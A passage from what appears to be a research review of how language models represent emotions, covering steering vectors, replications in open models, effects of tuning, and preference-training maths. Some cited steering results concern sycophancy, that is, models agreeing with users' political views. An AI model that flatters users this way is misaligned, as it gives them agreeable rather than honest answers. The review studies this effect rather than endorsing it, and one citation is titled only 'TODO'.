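The valence-arousal plane also doesn't explain some of the paper's own results. Adding the excitement vector at a strength of 0.20 raised refusals from 86.5% to 94%. The plane predicts a drop, because Llama rates excitement as very pleasant and very activated, and adding arousal reduces refusals. Vectors for anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness also raised refusals, possibly because all six vectors share whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. The plane lacks that shared part because Sun and colleagues removed the average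 across emotions before finding their axes. The vectors for single emotions therefore contain more than valence and arousal, but the extra part may be common to all emotions rather than specific to any of them.

The two steering studies also had different results for calm, which increased sycophancy in Claude, while lower arousal reduced it in Llama. Calm is also pleasant, so its valence might explain the increase in Claude. The tests were also very different. One used multiple-choice questions about politics, and the other checked whether the model would challenge an unlikely belief.

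### Steering by appraisals

Psychologists also use appraisal theory to distinguish emotions with similar valence and arousal. In this theory, an emotion depends on how a person judges a situation, including who is responsible for it, whether it is pleasant and whether they expected it. For example, you may feel angry if a friend misses your birthday but guilty if you miss theirs, because you hold a different person responsible.

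Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, steered models with appraisals, which are judgements about an event, such as who was responsible for it. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events whose writers had reported their emotion and 23 appraisals. For each appraisal, they trained a regression to predict the writer's rating from the model's hidden states, and used its weights as a steering vector. They then removed the part it shared with the other appraisals' vectors, so that steering towards "someone else is responsible" would not also make the model judge the event as less pleasant.

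The main tests used Llama 3.2 1B, a small tuned model. When the researchers steered the model to increase the responsibility of others, it labelled more events as anger, and when they reduced it, the model labelled more as guilt. Increasing pleasantness led to more labels of joy and pride. These effects appeared with steering at layer 9 of 16. Steering at earlier layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and steering at later layers had no effect.

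So a model can use a judgement about responsibility when it chooses between anger and guilt. The result does not completely rule out arousal as an explanation, because anger usually involves more arousal than guilt and the responsibility vector may carry some of that difference. A more basic limitation is that Tak and colleagues showed a change in the emotion the model attributed to someone, but did not test whether the model would then have given that person different advice. The paper is also inconsistent about what happened when the researchers increased both pleasantness and the responsibility of others. The text reports more pride and no joy, but the graph's caption reports more joy. Joy would fit the theory better, since people are usually proud of what they did themselves.

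Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, took the opposite approach to the same task by removing parts of the hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features that are often easy to interpret. Some features in Gemma 2 2B affected its scores for several emotions, while others mostly affected one. Anger and joy had more features of their own than disgust, which had only two strong ones. This is good evidence that the model uses emotion-specific information when it names an emotion. But the study covered only six basic emotions, so it didn't test finer distinctions such as the one between fear and nervousness.

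Other designs could not have detected a fine distinction. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered a model between anger and joy and asked people to rate the valence and coherence of the sentences it wrote. A sentence expressing anger and one expressing fear could get the same ratings on both.

### Replications in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so it matters whether the geometry appears in models they can inspect. The closest replication is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. It used the same 171 words and instructions, with 205,200 new stories by Claude, but ran the stories through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The second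 accounted for 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67.

Hollowell counts valence as replicated, but not arousal. The arousal component appeared only in later layers, and only when the analysis included a large set of emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, its median correlation with human ratings fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who had 27 emotions, found no single component that matched arousal well and needed regression to recover it. In Gemma, the third component (11.6%) was nearly as large as the second, so component size does not drop sharply after the first two.

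The ten clusters were less stable than the components. When Hollowell repeated the clustering from 50 random starting points, joy, anger and fear kept reappearing as groups, but roughly a third of the assignments changed from run to run. The boundaries between clusters are therefore a poor guide to which emotions the model treats as separate.

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller tuned models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Valence was again easy to find, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. It peaked in the first half of Gemma's layers and then faded, while in Apertus it appeared only in the second half. The correlation for arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, whichever model processed them. The team used only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in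 the original study, which may have made a weak pattern harder to detect.

Neither replication included steering. Studies of open models have confirmed that valence affects choices and arousal affects refusals, but the evidence for a contrast between "desperate" and "nervous" still comes only from Claude.

The Gemma vectors for closely related emotions may also differ very little. The cosine similarity was 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.933 between "afraid" and "terrified". If the vectors in each pair had the same length, they would differ by only 16% of that length in the first pair and 37% in the second. Hollowell also looked at the passages of ordinary text that most strongly activated 16 fear-related vectors. Many passages appeared for more than one vector, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Steering with either of those two would push the model in almost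 the same direction, so any difference in behaviour would be hard to detect.

### A test with guilt and shame

A direct test would steer a model with two emotions that have the same valence and arousal but make people behave differently. Guilt and shame are good candidates because both are unpleasant and neither is high in arousal. Psychologists often describe guilt as making people want to repair the harm they did, and shame as making them want to hide.

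Suppose a model working as an office assistant has accidentally deleted a colleague's file. If the model acts on the difference between guilt and shame, steering with "guilty" should make it more likely to admit the mistake and restore the file, and steering with "ashamed" should make it more likely to keep quiet or withdraw from the task. The researcher should count actions, such as whether the model restores the file, because the vector could produce apologetic wording just by making words like "sorry" more likely.

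To match the vectors exactly, the researcher can remove their valence and arousal. If a and b are directions of length 1 for valence and arousal, at right angles to each other, the new version of an emotion vector v is:

v′ = v − (v · a)a − (v · b)b

Both vectors then have no component along the valence or arousal axes, and the researcher can scale them to the same length. Since the axes may be imperfect, people should also rate some of the steered model's writing to check that its valence and arousal are the same in both conditions.

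The most convincing result would be a crossover, in which the guilt vector increases repair and reduces hiding while the shame vector does the reverse. If both vectors changed the same behaviour in the same direction, but by different amounts, one might just be stronger. Near-synonyms such as "guilty" and "remorseful" should have similar effects, and random directions should have little effect. The experiment would also need many runs, because with 50 runs per vector and rates near 50%, chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points. With 1,000 runs per vector, the typical chance gap is about 2 points.

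There does not seem to be a published steering study of guilt and shame, though Claude's 171 emotions include both. The nearest thing to a matched pair is in an appendix by Sun and colleagues, who steered Llama with anger and fear. The model had rated the two words almost identically:

| | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Valence (−1 to 1) | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| Arousal (−1 to 1) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Agreement with the user's politics, vector subtracted at 0.20 (78.2% without steering) | 79.0% | 72.4% |
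| The same, at 0.30 | 74.4% | 57.2% |
| Refusal of harmful requests, vector added at 0.30 (86.5% without steering) | 97.5% | 92.5% |

If the figures are right, removing fear lowered the model's agreement much more than removing anger did. That loosely fits human behavior, since frightened people often try to appease others. But according to the paper's text, disgust had the largest effect on agreement, at 11 points, while its table shows a 21-point drop for fear, so one of the two must be wrong or incomplete. The ratings also describe the words "anger" and "fear", while the vectors come from Reddit comments, so the vectors may differ more in valence and arousal than the ratings suggest. And anger and fear are much less alike than fear and nervousness.

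Even a clear result for guilt and shame would only show how the assistant behaves when researchers steer it towards an emotion, not how it responds to a user's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion along two sets of directions that are nearly at right angles. The vectors from the stories mostly match the set for the current speaker, so at the start of Claude's reply they reflect the tone of the reply more than the user's feelings. The "loving" vector, for example, became more active there whether the user was frightened, bored or angry. To test whether Claude would treat fear and nervousness differently in the person who wrote the hospital message, a researcher would have to steer with the vectors for the other speaker and see whether the advice changed.

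## What tuning changes in the emotion representations

Tuning changes how language models arrange emotions, but most of the measured changes are small. Hollowell found only slight shifts in Google's Gemma 2, and Keeman found that probes identified emotions almost as well after tuning as before. None of the comparisons shows tuning merging similar emotions such as guilt and regret. But most sum up many emotions in a single number, which could hide the merging of one close pair. They also measure the effect of tuning as a whole rather than preference training alone.

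### Gemma 2 before and after tuning

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* points out that any difference between Claude and base Gemma could come from the model family or the developer as well as from tuning. The follow-up study therefore compared base and tuned versions of the same models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All six models read the same stories, and Hollowell calculated a separate set of 171 emotion vectors for each. Before extracting vectors from the five new models, Hollowell registered what to measure, which way each measure should move, and how large a change had to be to count.

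| Change from base to tuned | 2B | 9B | 27B | Average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first component with human valence ratings | +0.054 | +0.062 | +0.052 | +0.056 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of the second component with human arousal ratings | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.089 | −0.083 | 0.15 |
| First component's share of variance (percentage points) | +0.27 | −0.69 | +0.54 | +0.04 | 1.0 |
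| Second component's share of variance (percentage points) | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 |
| Similarity of nine close pairs of emotions | +0.0012 | +0.0001 | +0.0059 | +0.0024 | 0.03 |

After tuning, the main axis correlated slightly more strongly with valence, and the second axis correlated slightly less strongly with arousal. Hollowell had predicted that both correlations would rise. If tuning made models sort emotions more by valence, the valence component should also explain more of the variance, but on average its share hardly changed.

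Hollowell also compared models by their tables of similarities between all 171 vectors. On a scale where 1 means identical tables, pairs of different models scored between 0.992 and 0.996. Two resampled versions of the same model usually scored at least 0.998, so the differences between models are larger than sampling noise. But a model's base and tuned versions differed no more than models of different sizes did.

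### Why "below the threshold" is not "no change"

None of the changes in the table reached its threshold, but some are probably real. Hollowell based the 0.15 threshold on the typical error in the difference between two correlations from separate samples of 45 emotions. But both versions of each model used the same 45 emotions. If the human ratings fit Gemma badly for a few of them, that misfit affects both correlations, and most of the error cancels out in the difference.

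To allow for this, Hollowell repeatedly resampled the 45 emotions and used each sample for both versions. The 95% interval was 0.030 to 0.091 for the rise in the valence correlation and 0.045 to 0.129 for the fall in the arousal correlation. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, but because neither interval includes zero, it makes a small, consistent effect of tuning more likely than no effect. Hollowell estimates that the threshold was six to fifteen times stricter than it needed to be.

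The 0.03 threshold for close pairs is a bigger problem for detecting blurring. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a similarity of 0.987 in the largest base model, so merging them completely would raise it by only 0.013. That is less than half the threshold, so a complete merger would count as no change.

The average can also hide a large change in one pair. If one of the nine pairs rose by 0.022 and the other eight stayed the same, the average would still be about 0.0024.

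When two vectors are already close, a small rise in similarity can noticeably shorten the distance between them. The average rise at 27 billion parameters was 0.0059. For two vectors of equal length, that rise would shorten the distance by about 6% if their similarity started at 0.95, and by about 26% if it started at 0.987. Hollowell's test of the average rise gave a p-value of 0.017, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The close pairs may have moved slightly closer together, especially in the largest model, but the evidence is weak.

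A different test gives better evidence that the vectors did not merge completely. Hollowell used about four fifths of the emotions to find the rotation and rescaling that best turned one model's vectors into another's, then applied them to predict the vectors of the remaining emotions. When the two models were the base and tuned versions of the same model, every prediction landed closest to the correct emotion's vector. The prediction for "scared", for example, landed closer to "scared" than to "afraid". If tuning had made those two vectors identical, at least some predictions should have landed on the wrong emotion.

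The tuned models keep separate average vectors for near-synonyms, but some of that separation may come from the vocabulary of the stories rather than from a concept of each emotion. When two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, the share of correct matches fell to between 87% and 92%. A method that used only word counts from the stories was right about 88% of the time.

The words that the vectors promote don't show a consistent loss across models either. Of twelve emotions, the number whose vectors mainly promoted fitting words fell from ten to seven after tuning in the smallest model, stayed at nine in the middle one, and rose from ten to eleven in the largest. "Afraid" and "nervous" were among the emotions that no longer met this standard in the smallest model, but both met it before and after tuning in the other two.

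### Guilt, regret and remorse moved far

A small average change can mean that every emotion moved a little or that a few moved a lot. To find out which happened, Hollowell placed each emotion on a plane formed by the two main axes, which roughly follow valence and arousal. Hollowell then rotated the base and tuned planes to match as closely as possible and measured how far each emotion had moved.

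At every model size, "regretful" was among the five emotions that moved furthest out of 171, "guilty" was in the top six, and "remorseful" was in the top thirteen. The full rankings were similar across sizes, with a correlation of 0.81 between the smallest and largest models. In the largest model, "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved further than the guilt-related emotions, but they did not lead at the other sizes.

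Guilt and regret are one of the pairs that preference training might blur, but the ranking doesn't show whether it did, because it only shows how far each emotion moved. If "guilty" and "regretful" moved the same distance in the same direction, they would be as far apart as before. The plane also leaves out about 60% of the variance in the largest model, which could include most of what separates guilt from regret. Hollowell has released the vectors, so other researchers can check whether the two moved closer together.

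It's also unclear why these emotions moved so far. Hollowell tested whether tuning mainly moves self-conscious moral emotions, a group that also includes shame, embarrassment and pride, and found no detectable effect. But the analysis included only seven such emotions, so it could have missed a large effect. Emotions that people rate as more activated tended to move further. However, a formula that combined these ratings with how early each emotion's word becomes readable was fitted to the smallest model, and it poorly predicted how emotions ranked by movement in the largest.

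Tuning may also make Gemma's guilt-related vectors less active. On neutral dialogues, "nostalgic", "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the ten vectors whose activity fell most in the largest model, while "resigned", "docile", "nervous" and "anxious" were among the ten that rose most. Hollowell then predicted that five of the vectors that had fallen, including the three for guilt, regret and remorse, would also fall in twelve new scenarios. All five fell, but the p-value for the three guilt-related vectors together was 0.056, and Hollowell counted the prediction as unconfirmed.

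### What fixed probes show in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the activity of the same emotion vectors in the base and tuned versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the emotions, activity in the two versions correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones.

The shift from outwardly expressive emotions to restrained ones was similar for neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that tuning made Claude's tone more subdued overall, rather than teaching it a new response to each kind of emotional situation.

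In one example, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens, and they don't want to hear that they should spend less time with it. The base model writes that it is honoured by the user's trust before it expresses concern. The tuned model expresses concern immediately and describes the isolation as a warning sign. The vectors for "listless", "droopy" and "sullen" were more active in the tuned model, and those for "smug" and "delighted" were less active. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the tuned model represents the assistant as concerned rather than judgmental.

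These changes don't imply that Claude distinguishes emotions less finely, because the representations of "sad", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" can all become more active without becoming more alike.

Fixed probes also can't show whether two emotion vectors have merged. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for what fear and nervousness have in common and the second for the difference between them. In the base model, a frightened message gives (1, 0.5) and a nervous one gives (1, −0.5). If tuning erases the difference, both messages give (1, 0).

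Sofroniew and colleagues took their vectors from the tuned model. In this example, the tuned model's vectors for "afraid" and "nervous" would both be (1, 0), and both would give the same reading for any message. The table shows the cosine similarity between each vector and each message's hidden state, with the reading for "afraid" first and the reading for "nervous" second:

| Source of the vectors | Model being measured | Frightened message | Nervous message |
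|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | Base | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Tuned model | Tuned | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Base model | Base | 1.00 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 1.00 |
| Base model | Tuned | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

With vectors from the tuned model, a researcher would see only that both emotions had become slightly more active, and couldn't tell from the readings that the base model had distinguished the two messages. With vectors from the base model, the researcher could detect the merger, but only by looking at the two messages separately. The average over both messages would show only that each vector's activity rose from 0.80 to 0.89.

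Claude's vectors for "afraid" and "nervous" have not merged completely, since they promote different words and activate in different situations. A partial merger could still have gone unnoticed. Sofroniew and colleagues say they did not try to measure changes in the vectors' directions.

Hollowell also applied fixed vectors to Gemma, and the results depended heavily on how the activity was processed before the comparison. At every size, activity in the base and tuned versions correlated above 0.99, but much of that agreement came from an average level of activity that all the dialogues shared. After Hollowell subtracted it, the correlation was 0.83 at 2 billion parameters, 0.95 at 27 billion and −0.12 at 9 billion. The negative result came from 21 unusually variable dimensions out of the 9-billion-parameter model's 3,584. Without them, the correlation was 0.96.

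The changes in Gemma had little in common with those in Claude. Across the emotions, the correlation between the two models' changes was between −0.24 and 0.23, depending on Gemma's size. "Reflective", for example, became more active in Claude but less active in the largest Gemma model. Claude's shift towards restrained emotions may therefore reflect the character Anthropic wanted rather than an effect of tuning in general. But the two studies also used different prompts and measured activity at different positions in the text, and these differences could explain the mismatch too.

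### Decoding and clusters in other models

A probe can test more directly whether tuning removes information about emotions. Keeman trained new probes for the base and tuned versions of three models, using the vignettes without emotion words. Keeman also calculated silhouette scores for how strongly the hidden states grouped by emotion, and for how strongly they grouped by whether the text contained emotion words:

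| Model | Probe for eight emotions (AUROC), base → tuned | Grouping by emotion, base → tuned | Grouping by presence of emotion words, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.954 → 0.933 | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.988 → 0.981 | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.989 → 0.987 | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 |

The probes did slightly worse after tuning in all three models, but the confidence intervals overlap for every pair, and the drop in the two larger models was less than 0.01. Tuning did not erase the differences among these eight emotions.

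The clusters changed more, and in opposite directions in the two models. In base Llama 3 8B, texts with emotion words mostly clustered together, whatever the emotion. After tuning, a text about grief was more likely to be near other texts about grief, whether or not they used words such as "devastated". In Gemma 2 9B, grouping by emotion weakened after tuning and grouping by wording strengthened. The clustering scores were all close to zero, so the groups overlapped heavily in every model.

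Llama 3 8B is the clearest case of tuning separating emotions rather than blurring them, at least for emotions as different as grief and rage. When Keeman compared vignettes with texts that contained emotion words, the average similarity between texts about different emotions fell from 0.945 to 0.780 after tuning. For texts about the same emotion, it fell only from 0.956 to 0.887.

Keeman's result for Gemma 2 9B may depend on the method. Hollowell used far more text for each emotion and found almost no change in the same model's emotion geometry. But Hollowell averaged hidden states over whole stories, while Keeman measured them at the point where the model was about to name an emotion. Tuning could affect how a model prepares its answer without changing how it represents a story. Keeman's result could also be partly chance, since the study used only 22 emotional texts per emotion, and Keeman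 treats this part as exploratory.

Other decoding studies also found little difference between base and tuned models. Hollowell reports that the probes Zhang and Zhong trained were 69% to 76% accurate on pretrained models, and that accuracy on fine-tuned models differed by only a few percentage points. Hollowell also describes a study by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which a "pain" vector separated painful sentences from similar painless ones about equally well in both kinds of model. These are all broad distinctions, which should survive tuning under both the preservation view and the inherited-coarseness view.

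### Similarity across six small models

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each version, Jeong calculated the distance between every pair of 21 emotion vectors and ranked the 210 pairs from closest to furthest. In five of the six models, the rankings before and after tuning were very similar:

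| Model | Correlation between base and tuned rankings |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.190 |

Jeong suggests that tuning reorganises emotions only in models that have not yet organised them well, such as the small Gemma 3 model. But the low correlation for Gemma 3 could come from unreliable measurements of the base model rather than from a large effect of tuning. The base model's hidden states for unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.997, and its later layers stopped giving valid numbers at the numerical precision Jeong used.

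The high correlations in the other five models don't rule out blurring between two similar emotions. Suppose "afraid" and "nervous" start as the tenth closest of the 210 pairs and then merge completely, becoming the closest. Nine other pairs each move down one place, but the correlation between the old and new rankings is still above 0.999. Any score based on hundreds of pairs has this weakness, including Hollowell's comparison of full similarity tables.

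Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that tuning spread emotion vectors apart in some models. It took the vectors from stories each model wrote and measured the average similarity between vectors, so a lower number means the emotions are further apart. The average fell from 0.633 to 0.441 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.531 to 0.493 in Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed in Mistral 7B.

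This result deserves little weight. The paper's list of models omits Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although both appear in its results. According to the later study, the earlier one ran these two models at reduced numerical precision. When Jeong repeated the measurement at higher precision, the new pattern of similarities correlated with the old one at only 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama.

Tuned models are also better at writing the story they are asked for. A base model that drifts off the subject will produce similar stories for "nervous" and "guilty", so its emotion vectors will be close together even if it can distinguish the two emotions. When all the models read the same passages, tuning had a smaller effect. It lowered the average similarity between emotion vectors from 0.668 to 0.596 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.630 to 0.606 in Llama 3.1 8B, and raised it slightly in Mistral.

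### Evidence that tuning distorts distances

Reichman, Avsian and Heck report the main evidence on the other side. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, they measured how well a model's distances between hidden states carry over from one kind of text to another. They first used neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten to express different emotions. They then used human-written texts, including tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories. Their main measure, Stress-2, compares the two sets of distances:

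Stress-2 = sum of (distance in one kind of text − distance in the other)² / sum of (distance in the first kind)²

A score of 0 means that the distances match perfectly. Tuning had opposite effects on the two model families for which they tested both versions:

| Model | English texts, base → tuned | Texts in other languages, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 → 0.22 | 0.18 → 0.22 |
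| OLMo 2 | 0.59 → 0.32 | 0.61 → 0.43 |

By this measure, the distances matched less well after tuning in Llama but better in OLMo 2. They did not match better in OLMo 2 by a second measure, of how much distances stretch or shrink, and about half the layers of the tuned model had high distortion. So each family gives some evidence that tuning disturbs the distances, though the evidence for OLMo 2 is mixed. The scores also varied a lot, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.15 for Llama, while the largest increase was 0.07.

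Other measures in the same study show the opposite trend. After tuning, the directions for each emotion in human-written and rewritten text were more alike. Their average similarity in English rose from 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama and from 0.88 to 0.90 in OLMo 2. Tuned models may therefore use a more consistent direction for an emotion such as fear, but place individual texts at less consistent distances.

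Even a clear rise in Stress-2 would not show that similar emotions had moved closer together. The measure compares two kinds of text within one model, so a tuned model gets a high score if it places human-written texts differently from rewritten ones. That could happen even if the model separated fear from nervousness well in both. The paper is also unclear about which distances the measure compares. In one place it describes relationships among emotions, and in another, pairs of texts that express the same emotion.

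Stress-2 is also insensitive to changes in close pairs. Suppose that in the first kind of text, fear and nervousness are 2 units apart, and each is 6 units from anger. If the distance between fear and nervousness is only 1 in the second kind, and the other two distances stay the same, the score is:

(2 − 1)² / (2² + 6² + 6²) = 1/76 ≈ 0.013

If all three distances shrink by 20% instead, their relative sizes stay the same, but the score is about three times as high, at 0.04. The distortion in Llama is a good reason to look for blurring, but it could have another cause.

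### Separating imitation from preference training

Even if a tuned model blurred guilt and regret, these comparisons couldn't show that preference training was the cause. Gemma's guilt vectors, for instance, might have changed because the example dialogues contained many apologies, because raters preferred answers with fewer apologies, or because the tuned model devotes less of its capacity to fiction.

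Researchers can separate these causes by comparing copies of a model from each stage of training. Laubrock did this for some models and argues that tuning changes how models read out what they represent.

There is little evidence on how emotion representations change at each stage of training. Berg and Kaiser found that OLMo 2's valence vector hardly changed during DPO, but that vector captures only the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, so their result can't show what happened to the differences between unpleasant emotions.

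*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) covers more emotions, but it studies ratings rather than hidden states. Seventy-two people and eight language models rated 270 everyday scenarios from 15 emotion categories on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. The models separated the emotions more sharply than people did. Their ratings differed more between emotions and varied less between scenarios for the same emotion.

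The researchers then gave the scenarios to six versions of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training. The sharp categories were already present after midtraining, and none of the kinds of tuning that followed changed them. If preference training blurred distinctions between emotions in general, the categories should have become less distinct. However, the midtrained version had already been trained on some assistant-like text.

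The prompts also named the emotion. A model read, for example, that it had felt guilty in a certain situation, and then rated the situation. This tests what the model associates with the word "guilty". A model could give very different ratings for guilt and regret when the prompt names them and still fail to identify which one a user feels.

Research on other kinds of information suggests that comparisons between base and finished models may mostly measure the effect of imitation training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested how well OLMo 2 7B kept track of information in its prompt:

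| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Recall failures out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| After imitation training | 58 |
| After DPO | 49 |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 48 |

A probe's accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 79% to 95% with imitation training and then levelling off. If emotions behaved the same way, a researcher who compared only the first and last versions of the model could easily credit preference training with a change that came before it.

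The same study followed an Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model's recall in the hardest reported condition fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. A model can therefore get worse at using information that a probe can still find. The preservation view would give the same explanation for a tuned model that stops distinguishing guilt from regret in its replies.

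Training can also compress a model's representations as a whole. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how many dimensions the representations effectively fill. In Tülu 3.1 8B, a tuned version of Llama 3.1, that number fell steadily during the last stage of reinforcement learning, but not during imitation training or DPO. The study did not test whether this compression affected how the model represents emotions. If it did, the cause would be rewards that a program can check rather than preference training.

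A direct test could compare Olmo 3 7B Instruct before and after DPO. A researcher would give both versions the same short texts about guilt and regret, leaving out the emotion words, and train a new probe on each version to tell the two emotions apart. With 1,000 test texts and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points or more would be easy to detect. The researcher should also test a distant pair, such as guilt and joy, because a drop only for guilt and regret would be good evidence of a loss of fine distinctions.

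The researcher would also need to check that the preferences, rather than extra training on new text, caused the change. One way is to train a second copy of the pre-DPO model to imitate the same preferred answers, without including the rejected ones. If only the DPO version then distinguished guilt from regret poorly, the comparison between better and worse answers would be the likely cause.

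## What follows when many emotions receive the same reward

In the standard mathematics of preference training, if two replies always get the same reward, ideal training doesn't change their relative frequency. This doesn't support the narrowing view's assumption that a reward which ignores a distinction will gradually remove it. Relative frequencies change when rewards differ, and at the settings developers normally use, a small and meaningless difference in reward can almost eliminate a tone from a model's replies.

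### From comparisons to a single score

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for predicting the winner of a comparison. It gives every reply a score, r, and assumes that:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

How often one reply is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, each is preferred half the time. The higher-scoring reply is preferred 57% of the time with a gap of 0.3, and 73% with a gap of 1. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a prompt doesn't change these percentages. A reply to a frightened user that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than a reply to a nervous user that scores 1.

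A reward model can learn only from the pairs that raters see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn broad preferences but not subtle ones. If raters always choose between a kind reply and a rude one, the reward model can learn that raters prefer kindness, but not which of several kind replies suits a frightened user.

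Developers often build a reward model by taking a language model after imitation training and adding a linear layer that turns a hidden state into one number. They usually take the hidden state from the end of the reply, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the score is half the first number and ignores the second. A reply suited to fear gives (2, 1) and a reply suited to nervousness gives (2, −1). Both score 1, but a probe that uses the second number can tell them apart. A hidden state in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so it could change in 3,583 independent directions without changing a score computed this way.

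A reward model can also compute several different scores from the same hidden states. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes reward models in which several scoring layers share one network, and each rater's preferences correspond to a different weighted mix of the layers' outputs.

A single score can still reward fine distinctions, because the reward model reads the user's message as well as the reply:

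| | Reply suited to fear | Reply suited to nervousness |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened user | 1 | 0 |
| Nervous user | 0 | 1 |

Each reply gets one score, but when two users feel different emotions and a different reply scores highest for each, a language model can earn full reward only by telling them apart. If both replies get the same score for both users, the model gets no reward for making that distinction.

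Raters consider many answers equally good. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched models, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). In UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, 17.0% of pairs had identical quality scores, according to *TODO* (2024). The usual training format can't record a tie, but if raters with no preference chose at random, a reward model could still learn nearly equal scores from enough comparisons.

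### The optimum of penalised training

Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. The usual objective is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

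At the best possible mix of replies, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. The net benefit of a little more probability must therefore be the same for every reply y:

reward(y) − β × log(new(y) / old(y)) = constant

Rearranging gives the new probabilities:

new(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. Dividing the formula for reply A by the formula for reply B removes Z:

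new(A) / new(B) = old(A) / old(B) × exp((reward(A) − reward(B)) / β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is exp(0), which is 1, so the two replies keep their old ratio whatever the value of β, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

### A worked example with four tones

Suppose a model can answer the hospital message in four tones, treating the situation as frightening, nerve-racking, sad or annoying. The reward model gives a reward of 1 to every reply in the first two tones and 0 to the rest. The last column shows what happens if replies in the nervous tone get an unjustified extra reward of 0.3.

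| Tone | Before training | Reward | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.1, with the extra 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 40% | 1 | 54% | 57% | 6% |
| Nervousness | 30% | 1 | 41% | 43% | 94% |
| Sadness | 20% | 0 | 4% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Annoyance | 10% | 0 | 2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The reward doesn't distinguish fear from nervousness, but their ratio stays at 4 to 3 for both values of β. The model loses the tones that score lower. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) proves the general result for rewards of 1 and 0: as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with the bad answers filtered out.

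The extra 0.3 in reward reduces the share of fearful replies far more. It corresponds to raters choosing the nervous reply 57% of the time, but at a β of 0.1 it multiplies that reply's odds by exp(3), or about 20. At a β of 0.5 it would multiply the odds by only 1.8, and fear would still make up 41% of replies.

Such a bonus could easily arise by accident. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many popular reward models score equally good answers differently.

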